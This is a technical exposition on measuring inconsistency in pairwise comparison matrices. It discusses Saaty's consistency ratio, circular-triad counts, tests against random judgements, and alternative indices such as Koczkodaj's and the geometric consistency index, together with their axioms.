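The correction can change whether a matrix passes the consistency test. Suppose a judge rates items 1 and 2 equal, 2 and 3 equal, and 3 and 4 equal, but item 1 four times as good as item 4, and skips the other two pairs. The best completion has a CI of 0.040, which is well below the limit of 0.088 for a complete matrix but above the correct limit of 0.031.

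Adjusted limits also let software check judgements as they come in. Ágoston and Csató applied them to an experiment in which a participant compared six summer houses. With the ordinary RI, the CR stayed below 0.10 throughout. With the adjusted RI, it jumped above the limit at the seventh of the 15 comparisons, where the participant rated house 2 seven times as good as house 4, although the completed matrix passed. Ágoston and Csató suggest reconsidering the seventh answer. But the earlier answers implied a ratio of 31.5, and the scale stops at 9, so even the highest permitted answer would have conflicted with them. The warning may therefore have more to do with the scale, or with the earlier answers, than with the seventh.

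The limit depends on the positions of the gaps as well as their number. With four items and two gaps, the missing pairs either share an item or do not. In their later paper, Ágoston and Csató went through all 83,521 matrices of each kind and found an RI of 0.3165 when the pairs share an item and 0.2646 when they don't. The earlier figure of 0.306 is an average of the two. Using the exact values changes the pass or fail result for 248 matrices where the missing pairs share an item and 1,156 where they don't. One of the 1,156 has judgements of 2 for item 1 over item 2, 4 for 2 over 3, 2 for 3 over 4 and 5 for 1 over 4. Its CI of 0.0284 is below the average limit of 0.0306 but above the exact limit of 0.0265.

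For a fixed number of gaps, their position matters less as the list grows, but it matters more as the number of gaps increases. With five items and five gaps, the lowest RI is 24 per cent below the highest. This matters most when every respondent in a survey skips the same pairs, because an RI averaged over all patterns is then wrong for everyone in the same direction.

Even the exact limits don't give random judges an equal chance of passing. The four-item pattern with the lower RI has the stricter limit, yet 16.3 per cent of its random matrices pass, compared with 14.8 per cent for the other pattern. Ágoston and Csató treated the 10 per cent rule as an established standard in 2021, but now write that such differences might call the rule's validity into question.

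## Do cyclic preferences show up in the largest eigenvalue?

Judgements can have a high consistency ratio because they are cyclic, or only because their strengths don't multiply as they should. The largest eigenvalue rises in both cases. To separate the two, we need a measure of cyclicity that ignores strength. The oldest such measure counts circular triads.

### Counting circular triads

Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the method of paired comparisons*, found a way to do this without examining every triad. Suppose there are no ties. Any three items then either form a circle or include one item that beats the other two. An item with a_i wins beats a_i(a_i − 1)/2 pairs of items, so it heads that many transitive triads. Subtracting all of these from the total number of triads leaves the number of circular ones:

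c = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ a_i(a_i − 1)/2

Mikhailov and Siraj's *Improving the Ordinal Inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices* contains a matrix that can serve as an example. An item wins a comparison when the entry in its row exceeds 1.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 7/4 | 3/4 | 5/2 | 7/4 | 3 |
| **2** | 4/7 | 1 | 3/4 | 9/4 | 9/4 | 2 |
| **3** | 4/3 | 4/3 | 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 2 |
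| **4** | 2/5 | 4/9 | 4/3 | 1 | 5/8 | 1 |
| **5** | 4/7 | 4/9 | 4/3 | 8/5 | 1 | 2 |

Five items form ten triads. Counting the transitive triads by the item that beats the other two gives 3 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 6, so the remaining four are circular. All four include item 3, which beats items 1 and 2 but loses to items 4 and 5, although 1 and 2 both beat 4 and 5.

A matrix without circular triads has no cycles of any length, so there is no need to look separately for longer ones, such as 1 over 5, 5 over 4, 4 over 3 and 3 over 1. In any cycle of four or more items, if the third item beats the first, the first three form a circular triad. If the first beats the third, the second can be dropped, which leaves a shorter cycle. Repeating this comparison always ends in a circular triad.

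The number of circles is greatest when the wins are spread as evenly as possible. For an odd number of items, each can win exactly half its comparisons, and the formula gives a maximum of (n³ − n)/24. For an even number, half the items win one comparison more than the other half, and the maximum is (n³ − 4n)/24. Kendall and Babington Smith used the maximum to define a coefficient of consistency:

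ζ = 1 − c/c_max

ζ is 1 when the judgements give a complete order and 0 when they are as circular as possible. Five items allow at most five circular triads, and Mikhailov and Siraj's matrix has four, so its ζ is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2.

This is worse than it may look, because random answers also give an average ζ above zero. If a judge tosses a coin for every pair, each triad has a probability of a quarter of being circular, because two of its eight possible outcomes are circular. Five items therefore give 2.5 circular triads on average, and an average ζ of 0.5. In general, the average ζ of random answers is 3/(n + 1) for odd n and 3/(n + 2) for even n. It falls to 0.3 for nine items, so a given ζ is a better result for a long list than for a short one.

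### Testing the count against chance

Kendall and Babington Smith also made the count into a significance test. The analyst calculates the probability that a judge who tossed a coin for each comparison would produce so few circles. If that probability is small, the analyst rejects the idea that the answers are random. Iida's *Ordinality Consistency Test about Items and Notation of a Pairwise Comparison Matrix* gives the limits for up to nine items. The table lists the limits for the 5 per cent level, together with the maximum number of circles and the number expected by chance.

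| Items | Triads | Most that can be circular | Expected by chance | Most allowed at the 5 per cent level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | no limit is low enough |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | no limit is low enough |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | no limit is low enough |
| 6 | 20 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | 35 | 14 | 8.75 | 3 |
| 8 | 56 | 20 | 14 | 7 |
| 9 | 84 | 30 | 21 | 13 |

For three to five items, the test cannot rule out chance even when there are no circles. Coin tosses produce a complete order 75 per cent of the time with three items, 37.5 per cent with four and 11.7 per cent with five, but only 2.2 per cent with six. The limit of one circle for six items is slightly generous, since 5.1 per cent of random judges meet it.

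Iida nevertheless allows no circles for three to five items, because answers can't do better than an order without circles. Iida also recommends the looser 10 per cent level for the AHP because human decisions are ambiguous. With five items, that level allows one circle, and 23 per cent of judges answering at random would have one circle or none.

The test has two uses, which differ in what the analyst assumes. In sensory testing, where people compare tastes or smells, the analyst assumes that the samples have a true order and tests whether the taster can detect it. Iida assumes that the decision maker is competent and tests whether the items can be put in order. The test is not strict enough for the second use. With nine items, answers containing 13 circular triads pass, although that is nearly half the maximum. Such answers are probably not random, but they are still far from forming a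 consistent order.

### The difficulty with ties

The formula for counting circular triads assumes that every comparison has a winner, but ties can also make a triad intransitive. For example, A may tie with both B and C although B beats C, or A may tie with B although A beats C and C beats B.

These cases can make ζ meaningless. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* gives an example with four items, in which item 1 beats item 2, item 3 beats item 4, and the other pairs tie. All four triads are intransitive, but four items without ties can have at most two intransitive triads, so ζ is −1. The paper therefore derives a new maximum for data with ties.

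Ties also make chance harder to define. If a random judge picks from all 17 values of the Saaty scale, the probability of a tie is 1/17. If the judge uses only the odd numbers and their reciprocals, it is 1/9, and if winning, losing and tying are equally likely, it is 1/3. Iida avoids this choice by removing ties before the test. When two tied items have the same results against everything else, they count as one item. When they don't, the judge reconsiders the comparisons, and if that fails, the analyst deletes one of the two items. This works for a few ties, but the test then applies to a smaller and partly revised set of answers.

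### When every preference has the same strength

The simplest way to connect the count with λmax is to remove all differences in strength. In *On a proposal of Jensen for the analysis of ordinal pairwise preferences*, Genest, Lapointe and Drury (1994) examined Jensen's proposal to apply Saaty's eigenvector method to purely ordinal data. Every win becomes the same number α > 1, and every loss becomes 1/α. The choice of α can affect both the ranking and the eigenvalue.

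For a circle of three items, the triad ratio d is α³, and the three-item formula gives

λmax = 1 + α + 1/α

If the preferences put the three items in order, d is only α, so the formula contains the cube root of α instead of α. With α = 2, the CR is 0.43 for the cycle and 0.05 for the order.

The circular case is just as simple for any odd number of items when each wins half its comparisons. Every row then contains a 1, (n − 1)/2 entries of α and (n − 1)/2 entries of 1/α. All the rows have the same sum, so equal weights solve the eigenvector equation and λmax is the row sum:

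λmax = 1 + (n − 1)(α + 1/α)/2

Subtracting n and dividing by n − 1 gives

CI = (α − 1)²/(2α)

The CI of a matrix that is as circular as possible doesn't depend on the number of items. When α = 2, it is 0.25 for both three items and nine. The CR still falls as items are added, because it divides the CI by an RI that grows with the number of items.

| Items | Circular triads when fully circular | CI when fully circular | CR when fully circular | CR of a complete order |
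|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 14 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 30 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

This seems to contradict Crawford and Williams's simulations, in which dividing by RI made judges of equal accuracy look equally consistent at every list size. When errors are random, the weights fit part of them, especially in short lists, and dividing by RI corrects for this. In a fully circular matrix, all the weights are equal and fit none of the inconsistency at any size, so the division has nothing to correct and makes long lists look more consistent than short ones.

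A fully circular matrix is also the most inconsistent one possible if no preference may be stronger than α. Replacing each judgement and its reciprocal by their average makes the matrix symmetric and cannot lower its largest eigenvalue. No average exceeds (α + 1/α)/2, so no row sum, and therefore no eigenvalue, can exceed the λmax just calculated. Ágoston and Csató credit Aupetit and Genest (1993) with the tight upper bound on CI for a bounded scale. With preferences of up to 9, CI cannot exceed 3.56, which a fully circular matrix of 9s reaches for any odd number of items.

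### How much does each circle add?

Between a complete order and a fully circular matrix, CI rises almost in proportion to the number of circles. This follows from the approximation of CI by half the mean squared logarithmic error. When α is close to 1, the eigenvector weights are nearly the geometric means, and the logarithm of an item's weight is its wins minus its losses, multiplied by ln α and divided by n. The part of the data that the weights explain therefore depends only on the sum of the squared differences between wins and losses. The number of circular triads fixes that sum, and working through the algebra gives

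CI ≈ (ln α)² × [(n − 2)/(6n) + 8c/(n²(n − 1))]

The first term in the brackets is the inconsistency of a complete order. It arises because all the preferences have the same strength, whereas consistency requires the strength of A over C to be the product of the strengths of A over B and B over C. The second term is the contribution of the circles. Exact calculations for five items show that the formula is still fairly accurate at α = 2.

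| Circular triads | λmax | CI by the formula | Exact CI | CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.195 | 0.048 | 0.049 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 5.366 | 0.086 | 0.091 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 5.541 | 0.125 | 0.135 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 6.000 | 0.240 | 0.250 | 0.22 |

Cyclic preferences do show up in the largest eigenvalue, and when all preferences are equally strong, the eigenvalue is close to a count of the cycles. In that case, a single cycle gives the same eigenvalue whether it involves the best three items, the worst three or the middle three.

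Still, one circular triad of 2s among five items passes the 10 per cent rule, but two fail. With nine items, each triad adds only about 0.004 to the CR, so a matrix of 2s can contain about a dozen and still pass.

Obata and Shiraishi give a result they proved with Daigo in 1998 about the characteristic polynomial, which determines λmax. The coefficient of λ to the power n − 3 is minus the sum of d + 1/d − 2 over all triads. If every preference has a strength of 2, a transitive triad contributes 0.5 to this sum and a circular one 6.125, about twelve times as much. The coefficient is then an exact linear function of the number of circular triads, but λmax is not, because with four or more items it also depends on the later coefficients.

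### Orders that fail and circles that pass

Once the strengths vary, a matrix without circles can have a higher CR than one with them. Suppose a judge prefers item 1 to item 2, item 2 to item 3 and item 1 to item 3, each by a factor of 9. These judgements are transitive, but the first two imply that item 1 is 81 times as good as item 3, so d is 81/9 = 9, λmax is 3.561 and the CR is 0.48. If the judge instead prefers item 1 to item 2, item 2 to item 3 and item 3 to item 1, each by a factor of 2, d is 8 and the CR is 0.43, so these circular judgements count as more consistent by Saaty's measure.

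Judgments can satisfy even a strict form of transitivity and still fail Saaty's test. Ramík and Vlach, in *Measuring Consistency and Inconsistency of Pair Comparison Systems*, distinguish three grades of transitivity for preferences expressed on a scale from 0 to 1. If a first item is preferred to a second and the second to a third, weak transitivity requires only that the first be preferred to the third. Moderate transitivity requires that preference to be at least as strong as the weaker of the other two, and strong transitivity requires it to be at least as strong as the stronger. The three 9s satisfy all three conditions when these are translated into ratios. They fail Saaty's test because consistency requires an 81 between the first and third items, and the scale stops at 9.

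Failures of this kind are common among the 4,913 possible three-item matrices. Of these matrices, 1,024 are circular triads, because a circle can run in two directions and each of its three preferences can have eight strengths. All the circular triads fail the 10 per cent rule, but more than half the matrices that fail are transitive. An analyst who takes a high CR as a sign of circular preferences will therefore often be wrong.

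The opposite error matters more, because a contradiction goes unnoticed. With three items it can't happen on the whole-number Saaty scale, where the weakest preference other than a tie is 2, so a circle has a d of at least 8, well above the 2.76 that the 10 per cent rule permits. But on a continuous scale, a circle with three preferences of equal strength α passes if α is below about 1.4.

Such weak preferences can occur in practice. Siraj (2011), in *Preference Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons in Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, notes that Saaty proposed values from 1.1 to 1.9 for items that closely resemble each other. A circle of three preferences of 1.4 has a CR of 0.099. With nine items, a fully circular matrix containing 30 circular triads passes when every preference is 1.7, also with a CR of 0.099. Its ζ is 0, the lowest possible value, and its nine weights are equal.

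Mikhailov and Siraj's five-item matrix passes for a similar reason. It has four circular triads, more than the 2.5 expected if coin tosses decided the judgements, but its CR is only 0.083. Its strongest preference is 2.5 and the four judgements involving item 3 are all 4/3, so each circle is a rather small contradiction in strength. The circles still matter for a ranking, because at least one judgement in each must disagree with the order of the weights, whatever weights an analyst chooses.

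### A matrix that passes with whole numbers

A cycle can go undetected for reasons other than weak preferences. Kwiesielewicz and van Uden (2004), in *Inconsistent and contradictory judgements in pairwise comparison method in the AHP*, showed that a matrix can pass the consistency test and still contain contradictory judgements. Their eight-item example, which Iida reproduces, uses only 1, 2, 4 and their reciprocals.

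| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| **2** | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 |
| **3** | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| **4** | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 |
| **5** | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| **6** | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 |
| **7** | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| **8** | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 |

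The judge prefers item 1 to item 2, item 2 to item 3 and item 3 to item 1, each by a factor of 2. In a matrix of only these three items, this cycle gives a CR of 0.43. In the eight-item matrix, CI is 0.0725 and CR is 0.05, half the permitted limit.

Iida prints the preference for item 2 over item 3 as 4, but the accompanying CI of 0.0725 is correct only if the value is 2. The example works only with a 2, because a 4 would give a CI of 0.148 and a CR of 0.105, and the matrix would narrowly fail the consistency test. The preferences are cyclic with either value.

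All the inconsistency comes from that one judgement. If the judge had called item 2 a quarter as good as item 3, the matrix would be perfectly consistent, with weights in the proportions 2, 1, 4, 1, 4, 1, 4, 1. The judgement is therefore too high by a factor of 8. It belongs to six triads, each with a ratio of 8 or 1/8, and every other triad is consistent. In this special case the characteristic polynomial reduces to

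λ²(λ − 8) = 6 × (8 + 1/8 − 2) = 36.75

which gives λmax = 8.508. The error is large and the preference points the wrong way, but CI averages it with 27 other judgements that agree with each other.

Iida describes the matrix as containing many circular triads, which is true only if triads with ties count. Only the triad of items 1, 2 and 3 is a circle of strict preferences. The other five triads containing items 2 and 3 are intransitive because of a tie. For example, item 3 beats item 4 and item 4 ties with item 2, but item 2 beats item 3.

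Iida's procedure for ties quickly leads to the faulty judgement. Items 5 and 7 have identical rows, as do items 4, 6 and 8, so the eight items shrink to five. Items 2 and 4 then tie but compare differently with item 3, so the judge has to reconsider. If the judge reverses the preference between items 2 and 3 and makes it 4 to 1, the remaining duplicates disappear and three items are left in a clear order. The matrix passes the ordinal test only after this correction.

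It is harder to establish how often real matrices behave like this. In *A heuristic method to rectify intransitive judgments in pairwise comparison matrices*, Siraj, Mikhailov and Keane (2012) found that a relatively high percentage of simulated matrices satisfying the 10 per cent rule were intransitive. They also found that combining the judgements of a group does not necessarily reduce intransitivity. Simulated percentages depend on the kind of judge simulated, so they show that the problem isn't confined to specially constructed examples, but they don't show how common it is among people.

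### How low must the ratio be to rule out a circle?

An exact guarantee follows from the error factors. λmax − n is the sum of e + 1/e − 2 over all pairs, divided by n, and no term is negative. The three judgements in a circle have error factors whose product is the product of the three preferences, because the weights cancel. On the whole-number scale that product is at least 8. The three terms add up to the least when the factors are equal, so each factor is then at least 2 and the terms add up to at least 1.5. Any matrix with a circular triad therefore has

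CI ≥ 1.5/(n(n − 1))

A CI below this value rules out circular triads, although it does not rule out intransitive ties.

| Items | CI below which no circle is possible | Corresponding CR |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.075 | 0.067 |
| 6 | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| 7 | 0.036 | 0.027 |
| 8 | 0.027 | 0.019 |
| 9 | 0.021 | 0.014 |

Saaty's limit of 0.10 thus rules out cyclic preferences among three or four items, but not among five or more. The stricter limits in the table could not be raised much without letting cycles through. For example, nine items whose judgements are consistent except for one cycle, in which each item is preferred to the next by a judgement of 2, have a CR of 0.015, barely above the limit for nine items.

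These limits are too strict for practical use, though. A complete order in which every preference is 2 has a CR of about 0.044, so the limits would reject it when there are six or more items, even though it contains no circles. On a continuous scale, no limit above zero guarantees that there are no circles, because a circle can be arbitrarily weak.

Researchers have therefore looked for thresholds that make circles unlikely rather than impossible. Amenta, Lucadamo and Marcarelli (2018), in *Approximate thresholds for Salo-Hamalainen index*, used simulation to set one for Salo and Hämäläinen's index, which measures how widely the direct and indirect estimates of each ratio spread. Amenta, Lucadamo and Marcarelli (2019), in *Transitivity thresholds for Salo-Hamalainen index*, extended the work to more than three items. Below the threshold, all methods of deriving the weights give the same ranking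 "with a high probability", and only the strengths differ. Someone who needs only a ranking may then keep judgements that exceed the ordinary consistency threshold, so many judges like the one who answered with three 9s would not have to revise their answers.

The choice of threshold can affect a survey's result. Amenta, Lucadamo and Marcarelli (2020), in *Determining the importance of hotel services by using transitivity thresholds*, asked more than 300 hotel customers to compare food, cleanliness, staff, comfort and value for money. Using a transitivity threshold instead of Saaty's could change the ranking of the services, presumably because it keeps different customers in the sample. Mi, Liao and Zeng (2022) derived similar approximate thresholds for group decisions, where contradictory comparisons may remain even after the members have reached sufficient consensus.

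The reliability of such a threshold depends on the simulation behind it. Matrices filled at random from the Saaty scale contain mostly strong preferences, so their cycles produce high index values. A judge comparing nearly equal items will have weaker preferences and can produce cycles at much lower values. If the simulated judgements are stronger than the real ones, the stated probability of transitivity will be too high.

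There is little reason to accept this uncertainty when the judgements are available. Mikhailov and Siraj recommend checking for cycles as well as calculating the CR, and Kwiesielewicz and van Uden give an algorithm for finding contradictions. *Indagare le condizioni che assicurino l’affidabilità dei vettori priorità* uses a partial order on the rows of the matrix instead of an index. If this order ranks all the rows, the matrix is transitive and the weights proposed in the literature give the same ranking.

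Iida's check is the easiest to do by hand. The analyst counts each item's wins, and there are no ties or circles exactly when the counts are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n − 1, each occurring once. In Mikhailov and Siraj's matrix the counts are 3, 2, 2, 1 and 2. The matrix has no ties, so the repeated 2 means it contains a circle, even though its CR of 0.083 is low enough to be accepted.

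## What other measures of inconsistency are there, and what do they catch?

Saaty's CI averages the errors in all the judgements, so a matrix can pass the 10 per cent rule even if it contains one badly wrong judgement. Other inconsistency indices summarise the same judgements differently, and some would flag that matrix. *A survey of inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons* (Brunelli, 2018) gives formulas for sixteen indices. The most useful to compare with CI are Koczkodaj's index, the Peláez and Lamata index and the geometric consistency index. An analyst can calculate all three from the triad ratios d = a_ij × a_jk / a_ik, without finding an eigenvalue.

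### Three indices from the same triads

Koczkodaj's index, which dates from 1993, is the inconsistency of the worst triad:

K = the largest value of 1 − min(d, 1/d) among all the triads

Koczkodaj's index is 0 for a consistent matrix and approaches 1, without reaching it, as inconsistency grows. A triad scores 0.5 if its direct judgement is half or double the value implied by the other two, and 0.75 if it is a quarter or four times that value.

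Peláez and Lamata (2003) average d + 1/d − 2 over all triads. This average has no upper limit, and large misfits dominate it.

The geometric consistency index is the measure Crawford and Williams proposed in 1985, under a later name. It uses the error factors e_ij, calculated from the geometric mean weights:

GCI = 2/((n − 1)(n − 2)) × Σ_{i<j} (ln e_ij)²

This equals one third of the average of (ln d)² over all the triads. With three items, for example, each of the three logarithmic errors is a third of ln d in size, so their squares add up to (ln d)²/3.

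The four chairs of the brightness experiment give these values.

| Triad | d | 1 − min(d, 1/d) | d + 1/d − 2 | (ln d)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5 × 4 / 6 = 3.33 | 0.70 | 1.63 | 1.45 |
| A, B, D | 5 × 6 / 7 = 4.29 | 0.77 | 2.52 | 2.12 |
| A, C, D | 6 × 4 / 7 = 3.43 | 0.71 | 1.72 | 1.52 |
| B, C, D | 4 × 4 / 6 = 2.67 | 0.63 | 1.04 | 0.96 |

Koczkodaj's index is the largest number in its column, 0.77. The Peláez and Lamata index is the average of the next column, 1.73. The geometric index is a third of the average of the last column, which gives 0.50.

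The geometric index is the easiest to interpret because it estimates the variance of the judge's logarithmic errors. An index of 0.50 gives a standard deviation of 0.71, which corresponds to a typical error factor of 2.0. The observer's true figure was 1.76, so the estimate is fair given only six judgements. The index also converts roughly into Saaty's ratio. Since CI is about half the mean squared logarithmic error, a CR of 0.10 corresponds to a geometric index of about 0.35 for four items and 0.37 for five or more.

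The Peláez and Lamata index is closely related to the eigenvalue. As Brunelli and Fedrizzi (2013) note in *Axiomatic properties of inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons*, each triad's term is the determinant of the triad's three-by-three matrix. Apart from their signs, the coefficients of a characteristic polynomial are sums of such determinants. The coefficient of λ to the power n − 3 is therefore the index multiplied by the number of triads, with the sign reversed, which explains the 1998 result of Shiraishi, Obata and Daigo about that coefficient. Obata and Shiraishi credit this link to Brunelli, Critch and Fedrizzi in 2013. For the chairs, the terms add up to 6.91 and the polynomial is λ⁴ − 4λ³ − 6.91λ − 2.72, whose largest root is again 4.39.

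With three items there is only one triad, so CI and all three alternatives rank matrices in the same order. Saaty's consistency ratio limit of 0.10 then corresponds to a Koczkodaj index of 0.64. The indices can rank matrices differently only when there are several triads to combine.

### One wrong judgement among many

The earlier example of six equal items with one wrong judgement comes from Koczkodaj and Szwarc's attack on CI in *On Axiomatization of Inconsistency Indicators for Pairwise Comparisons*. With n items and a wrong judgement of x, that judgement belongs to n − 2 triads, each out by a factor of x, and all the other triads are consistent. The matrix has only three different rows, so every coefficient of its characteristic polynomial after that of λ to the power n − 3 is zero. This leaves

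λ²(λ − n) = (n − 2)(x + 1/x − 2)

Suppose x is 9, the strongest preference on the Saaty scale.

| Items | Triads containing the error | λmax | CR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 of 1 | 3.561 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 2 of 4 | 4.656 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 3 of 10 | 5.665 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 4 of 20 | 6.644 | 0.104 |
| 7 | 5 of 35 | 7.613 | 0.077 |
| 9 | 7 of 84 | 9.546 | 0.047 |

With seven or more items, the matrix passes Saaty's test, even though the judge rated two items equal to each of the rest and one of the two nine times as good as the other. Koczkodaj's index is 1 − 1/9 = 0.89 at every size. With seven items, the error raises the favoured item's geometric mean weight from 0.143 to 0.193 and lowers the other's to 0.103.

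Koczkodaj and Szwarc calculated the largest x that passes at each size. It is 2.62 for three items, 4.17 for four, 6.18 for five, 8.75 for six and 11.7 for seven. The equation also applies when the items are not equal, because dividing each judgement by its consistent value leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. Kwiesielewicz and van Uden's eight-item matrix, with its one contradictory judgement, is the same case with n = 8 and x = 8.

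A low CR does put some limit on how inconsistent the worst triad can be. The reasoning that gave a minimum CI for matrices with a circle applies to any triad. If a triad is out by a factor of d, λmax exceeds n by at least 3(t + 1/t − 2)/n, where t is the cube root of d. Koczkodaj and Szwarc prove a slightly weaker bound in the same way. In a four-item matrix that passes the 10 per cent rule, therefore, no triad can be out by more than a factor of 5.9, but with seven items the limit rises to about 45.

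An obvious defence of CI is that only one judgement in the first matrix is wrong. The paper therefore gives a second matrix, in which the items form an order and every preference has the same strength x. Every triad is then out by a factor of x, but the matrix still passes with x = 2.25 and four items, or x = 2.84 and seven. This example is less damaging to CI, because the ranking is clear and the judge has merely given the same answer to every question. With four items and x = 2.25, the eigenvector makes each item 1.5 times as good as the next. Two of the six judgements fit these weights exactly, and the other four are out by a factor of 1.5.

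Koczkodaj's index is 1 − 1/x for both matrices, so it can't distinguish a judge who made one slip from one who misjudged every triad. This weakness is clearer when we compare the index with the others on matrices from earlier examples.

| Matrix | CR | Koczkodaj | Peláez and Lamata | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four chairs | 0.14 | 0.77 | 1.73 | 0.50 |
| Mikhailov and Siraj's five items, with four circles | 0.08 | 0.78 | 1.03 | 0.30 |
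| Kwiesielewicz and van Uden's eight items, with one contradictory judgement | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Seven items, fully circular, every preference 2 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 2.75 | 0.67 |
| Seven equal items with one judgement of 9 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 1.02 | 0.23 |
| Seven items in order, every preference 9 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 7.11 | 1.61 |

The third and fourth matrices have the same Koczkodaj index, even though changing a single judgement would make one of them consistent, while in the other every item wins half its comparisons and nothing supports any ranking. The three averaging indices separate these two easily, but they give low values to the matrices with a single gross error. The geometric index, with limits of 0.35 and 0.37, passes and fails the same matrices as CR.

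It is sensible to report a worst-case index next to an averaging one. Brunelli gives similar advice, based on a simulation of six-item matrices with random errors. A core group of the sixteen indices ranked the matrices almost identically, with rank correlations above 0.95, while a few indices ranked them differently. Reporting a second index from the core group therefore adds little information.

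Koczkodaj's index also needs a limit, and Koczkodaj and Szwarc recommend re-examining any matrix above 1/3, meaning any with a triad inconsistent by more than a factor of 1.5. They acknowledge that thresholds are arbitrary or heuristic, like the 0.05 that statisticians use for significance. With three items, 1/3 corresponds to a CR of only 0.016. This limit is too strict when judgments must be whole numbers, because a perfectly consistent judge whose true ratios are 1.55, 1.55 and 2.40 would round all three to 2, giving an index of 0.5.

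### Properties that any index should have

With so many indices in use, Brunelli and Fedrizzi proposed five properties, or axioms, that a function must satisfy to count as a measure of inconsistency. Brunelli (2015), in *Studying a set of properties of inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons*, added a sixth, reversal, and gave the results for eleven indices.

| Property | What it requires | Indices known to fail |
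|---|---|---|
| Detection | All consistent matrices have the same value, and no inconsistent matrix has it | None |
| Relabelling | Numbering the items differently changes nothing | None |
| Intensification | Raising every judgement to the same power above 1 never lowers the index | Golden and Wang; harmonic; ambiguity; cosine |
| Single change | Moving one judgement of a consistent matrix further from its consistent value never lowers the index | Relative error; Ramík and Korviny |
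| Continuity | A tiny change in the judgements never makes the index jump | Relative error |
| Reversal | Reversing every preference changes nothing | None |

CI, Koczkodaj's index, the Peláez and Lamata index, the geometric index and an index by Wu and Xu have all six properties. The other six indices each lack at least one.

Intensification means strengthening every preference in the matrix, which should make any contradictions among them more visible. Most ways of doing this would create new contradictions, but raising every entry to the same power does not, because if a_ij × a_jk = a_ik, the same equation holds for the squares or cubes. Brunelli and Fedrizzi show that no other continuous transformation keeps every consistent matrix consistent. Cubing the entries turns a cycle of 2s into a cycle of 8s, and a sensible index should not fall when this happens.

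Some indices can fall as inconsistent judgements grow stronger, when they should rise. The harmonic consistency index of Stein and Mizzi, which uses the sums of the columns, does this in one four-item example, where it first rises and then falls towards its value for perfect consistency. The ambiguity index of Salo and Hämäläinen, for which Amenta, Lucadamo and Marcarelli set their transitivity thresholds, has the same fault. Brunelli starts from judgements of 2, 8 and 2, where the direct judgement of 8 is twice the 4 implied by the other two. Squaring the original judgements raises this misfit from a factor of 2 to 4, and cubing them raises it to 8, but the index falls from 0.119 to 0.109 and 0.068. The squared and cubed matrices contain a 64 and a 512, so they cannot occur on the Saaty scale, which stops at 9. On an unlimited scale the index could mislead badly. Brunelli repairs it by removing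 its denominator.

Barzilai's relative error divides the sum of the squared logarithmic errors by the sum of the squared logarithms of the judgements. This gives the share of the judge's preferences that no set of weights can explain. Its flaw is that a tiny change in the judgements can move it from 0 to its maximum of 1. If A is preferred to B, B to C and C to A, all by the same ratio, the index is 1 even when that ratio is only 1.01, but it is 0 when all three items are judged equal.

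This is a defect for someone who wants the size of the errors, but it may be an advantage for someone who wants to know whether the data support a ranking. The relative error is 0.09 for the four chairs and 0.54 for Mikhailov and Siraj's circular matrix, yet the chairs fail the CR test and the circular matrix passes it.

*An Overview and Comparison of Axiomatization Structures Regarding Inconsistency Indices' Properties* (Pant, Kumar and Mazurek, 2024) reports a result showing that this conflict is unavoidable. In 2016 Brunelli considered the requirement that a matrix with more intransitive triads should never have a lower index than one with fewer. No index can satisfy this along with detection and continuity. Continuity forces the index of a circle towards the value for a consistent matrix as the preferences weaken, but the new requirement would keep it at least as high as the index of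 every transitive matrix, including the very inconsistent one with three 9s. A continuous index of consistency therefore cannot replace Kendall and Babington Smith's count of circles.

Some strange indices also satisfy all six properties. *Axiomatizations of inconsistency indices for triads* constructs one that adds up the plain differences between each judgement and the value the other two imply. Suppose a judge rates A and B equal, A three times as good as C, and B twice as good as C. If C is divisible and the analyst replaces it with half of C, the last two judgements become 6 and 4. The triad is out by a factor of 1.5 both times, but the index rises from 3.17 to 5.

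### Worst triad or average?

Koczkodaj and Szwarc proposed their own axioms for single triads. A consistent triad scores 0, every triad scores below 1, and moving a triad further from consistency raises its score. They defended the third axiom by arguing that making a triad less consistent cannot make the whole matrix more consistent. According to Pant and colleagues, Brunelli refuted this argument with a five-item example. In a matrix of n items, each judgement belongs to n − 2 triads, which is three in this case. Changing one judgement made one triad less consistent but improved the other two, and the whole matrix became more consistent.

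Koczkodaj and Urban revised the system in 2018 and extended it to whole matrices. Their version requires an index to lie between 0 and 1, which excludes CI. This requirement matters little, because dividing any non-negative index x by x + 1 brings it into that range without changing which of two matrices is rated more inconsistent.

Their other new axiom requires a matrix to be at least as inconsistent as every smaller matrix inside it, so that adding items can never lower the index. CI violates this. Obata and Shiraishi's five-item matrix has a CI of 0.188, but the four items left after omitting item 2 have a CI of 0.282. Koczkodaj's index satisfies the axiom because adding an item leaves the old worst triad in place.

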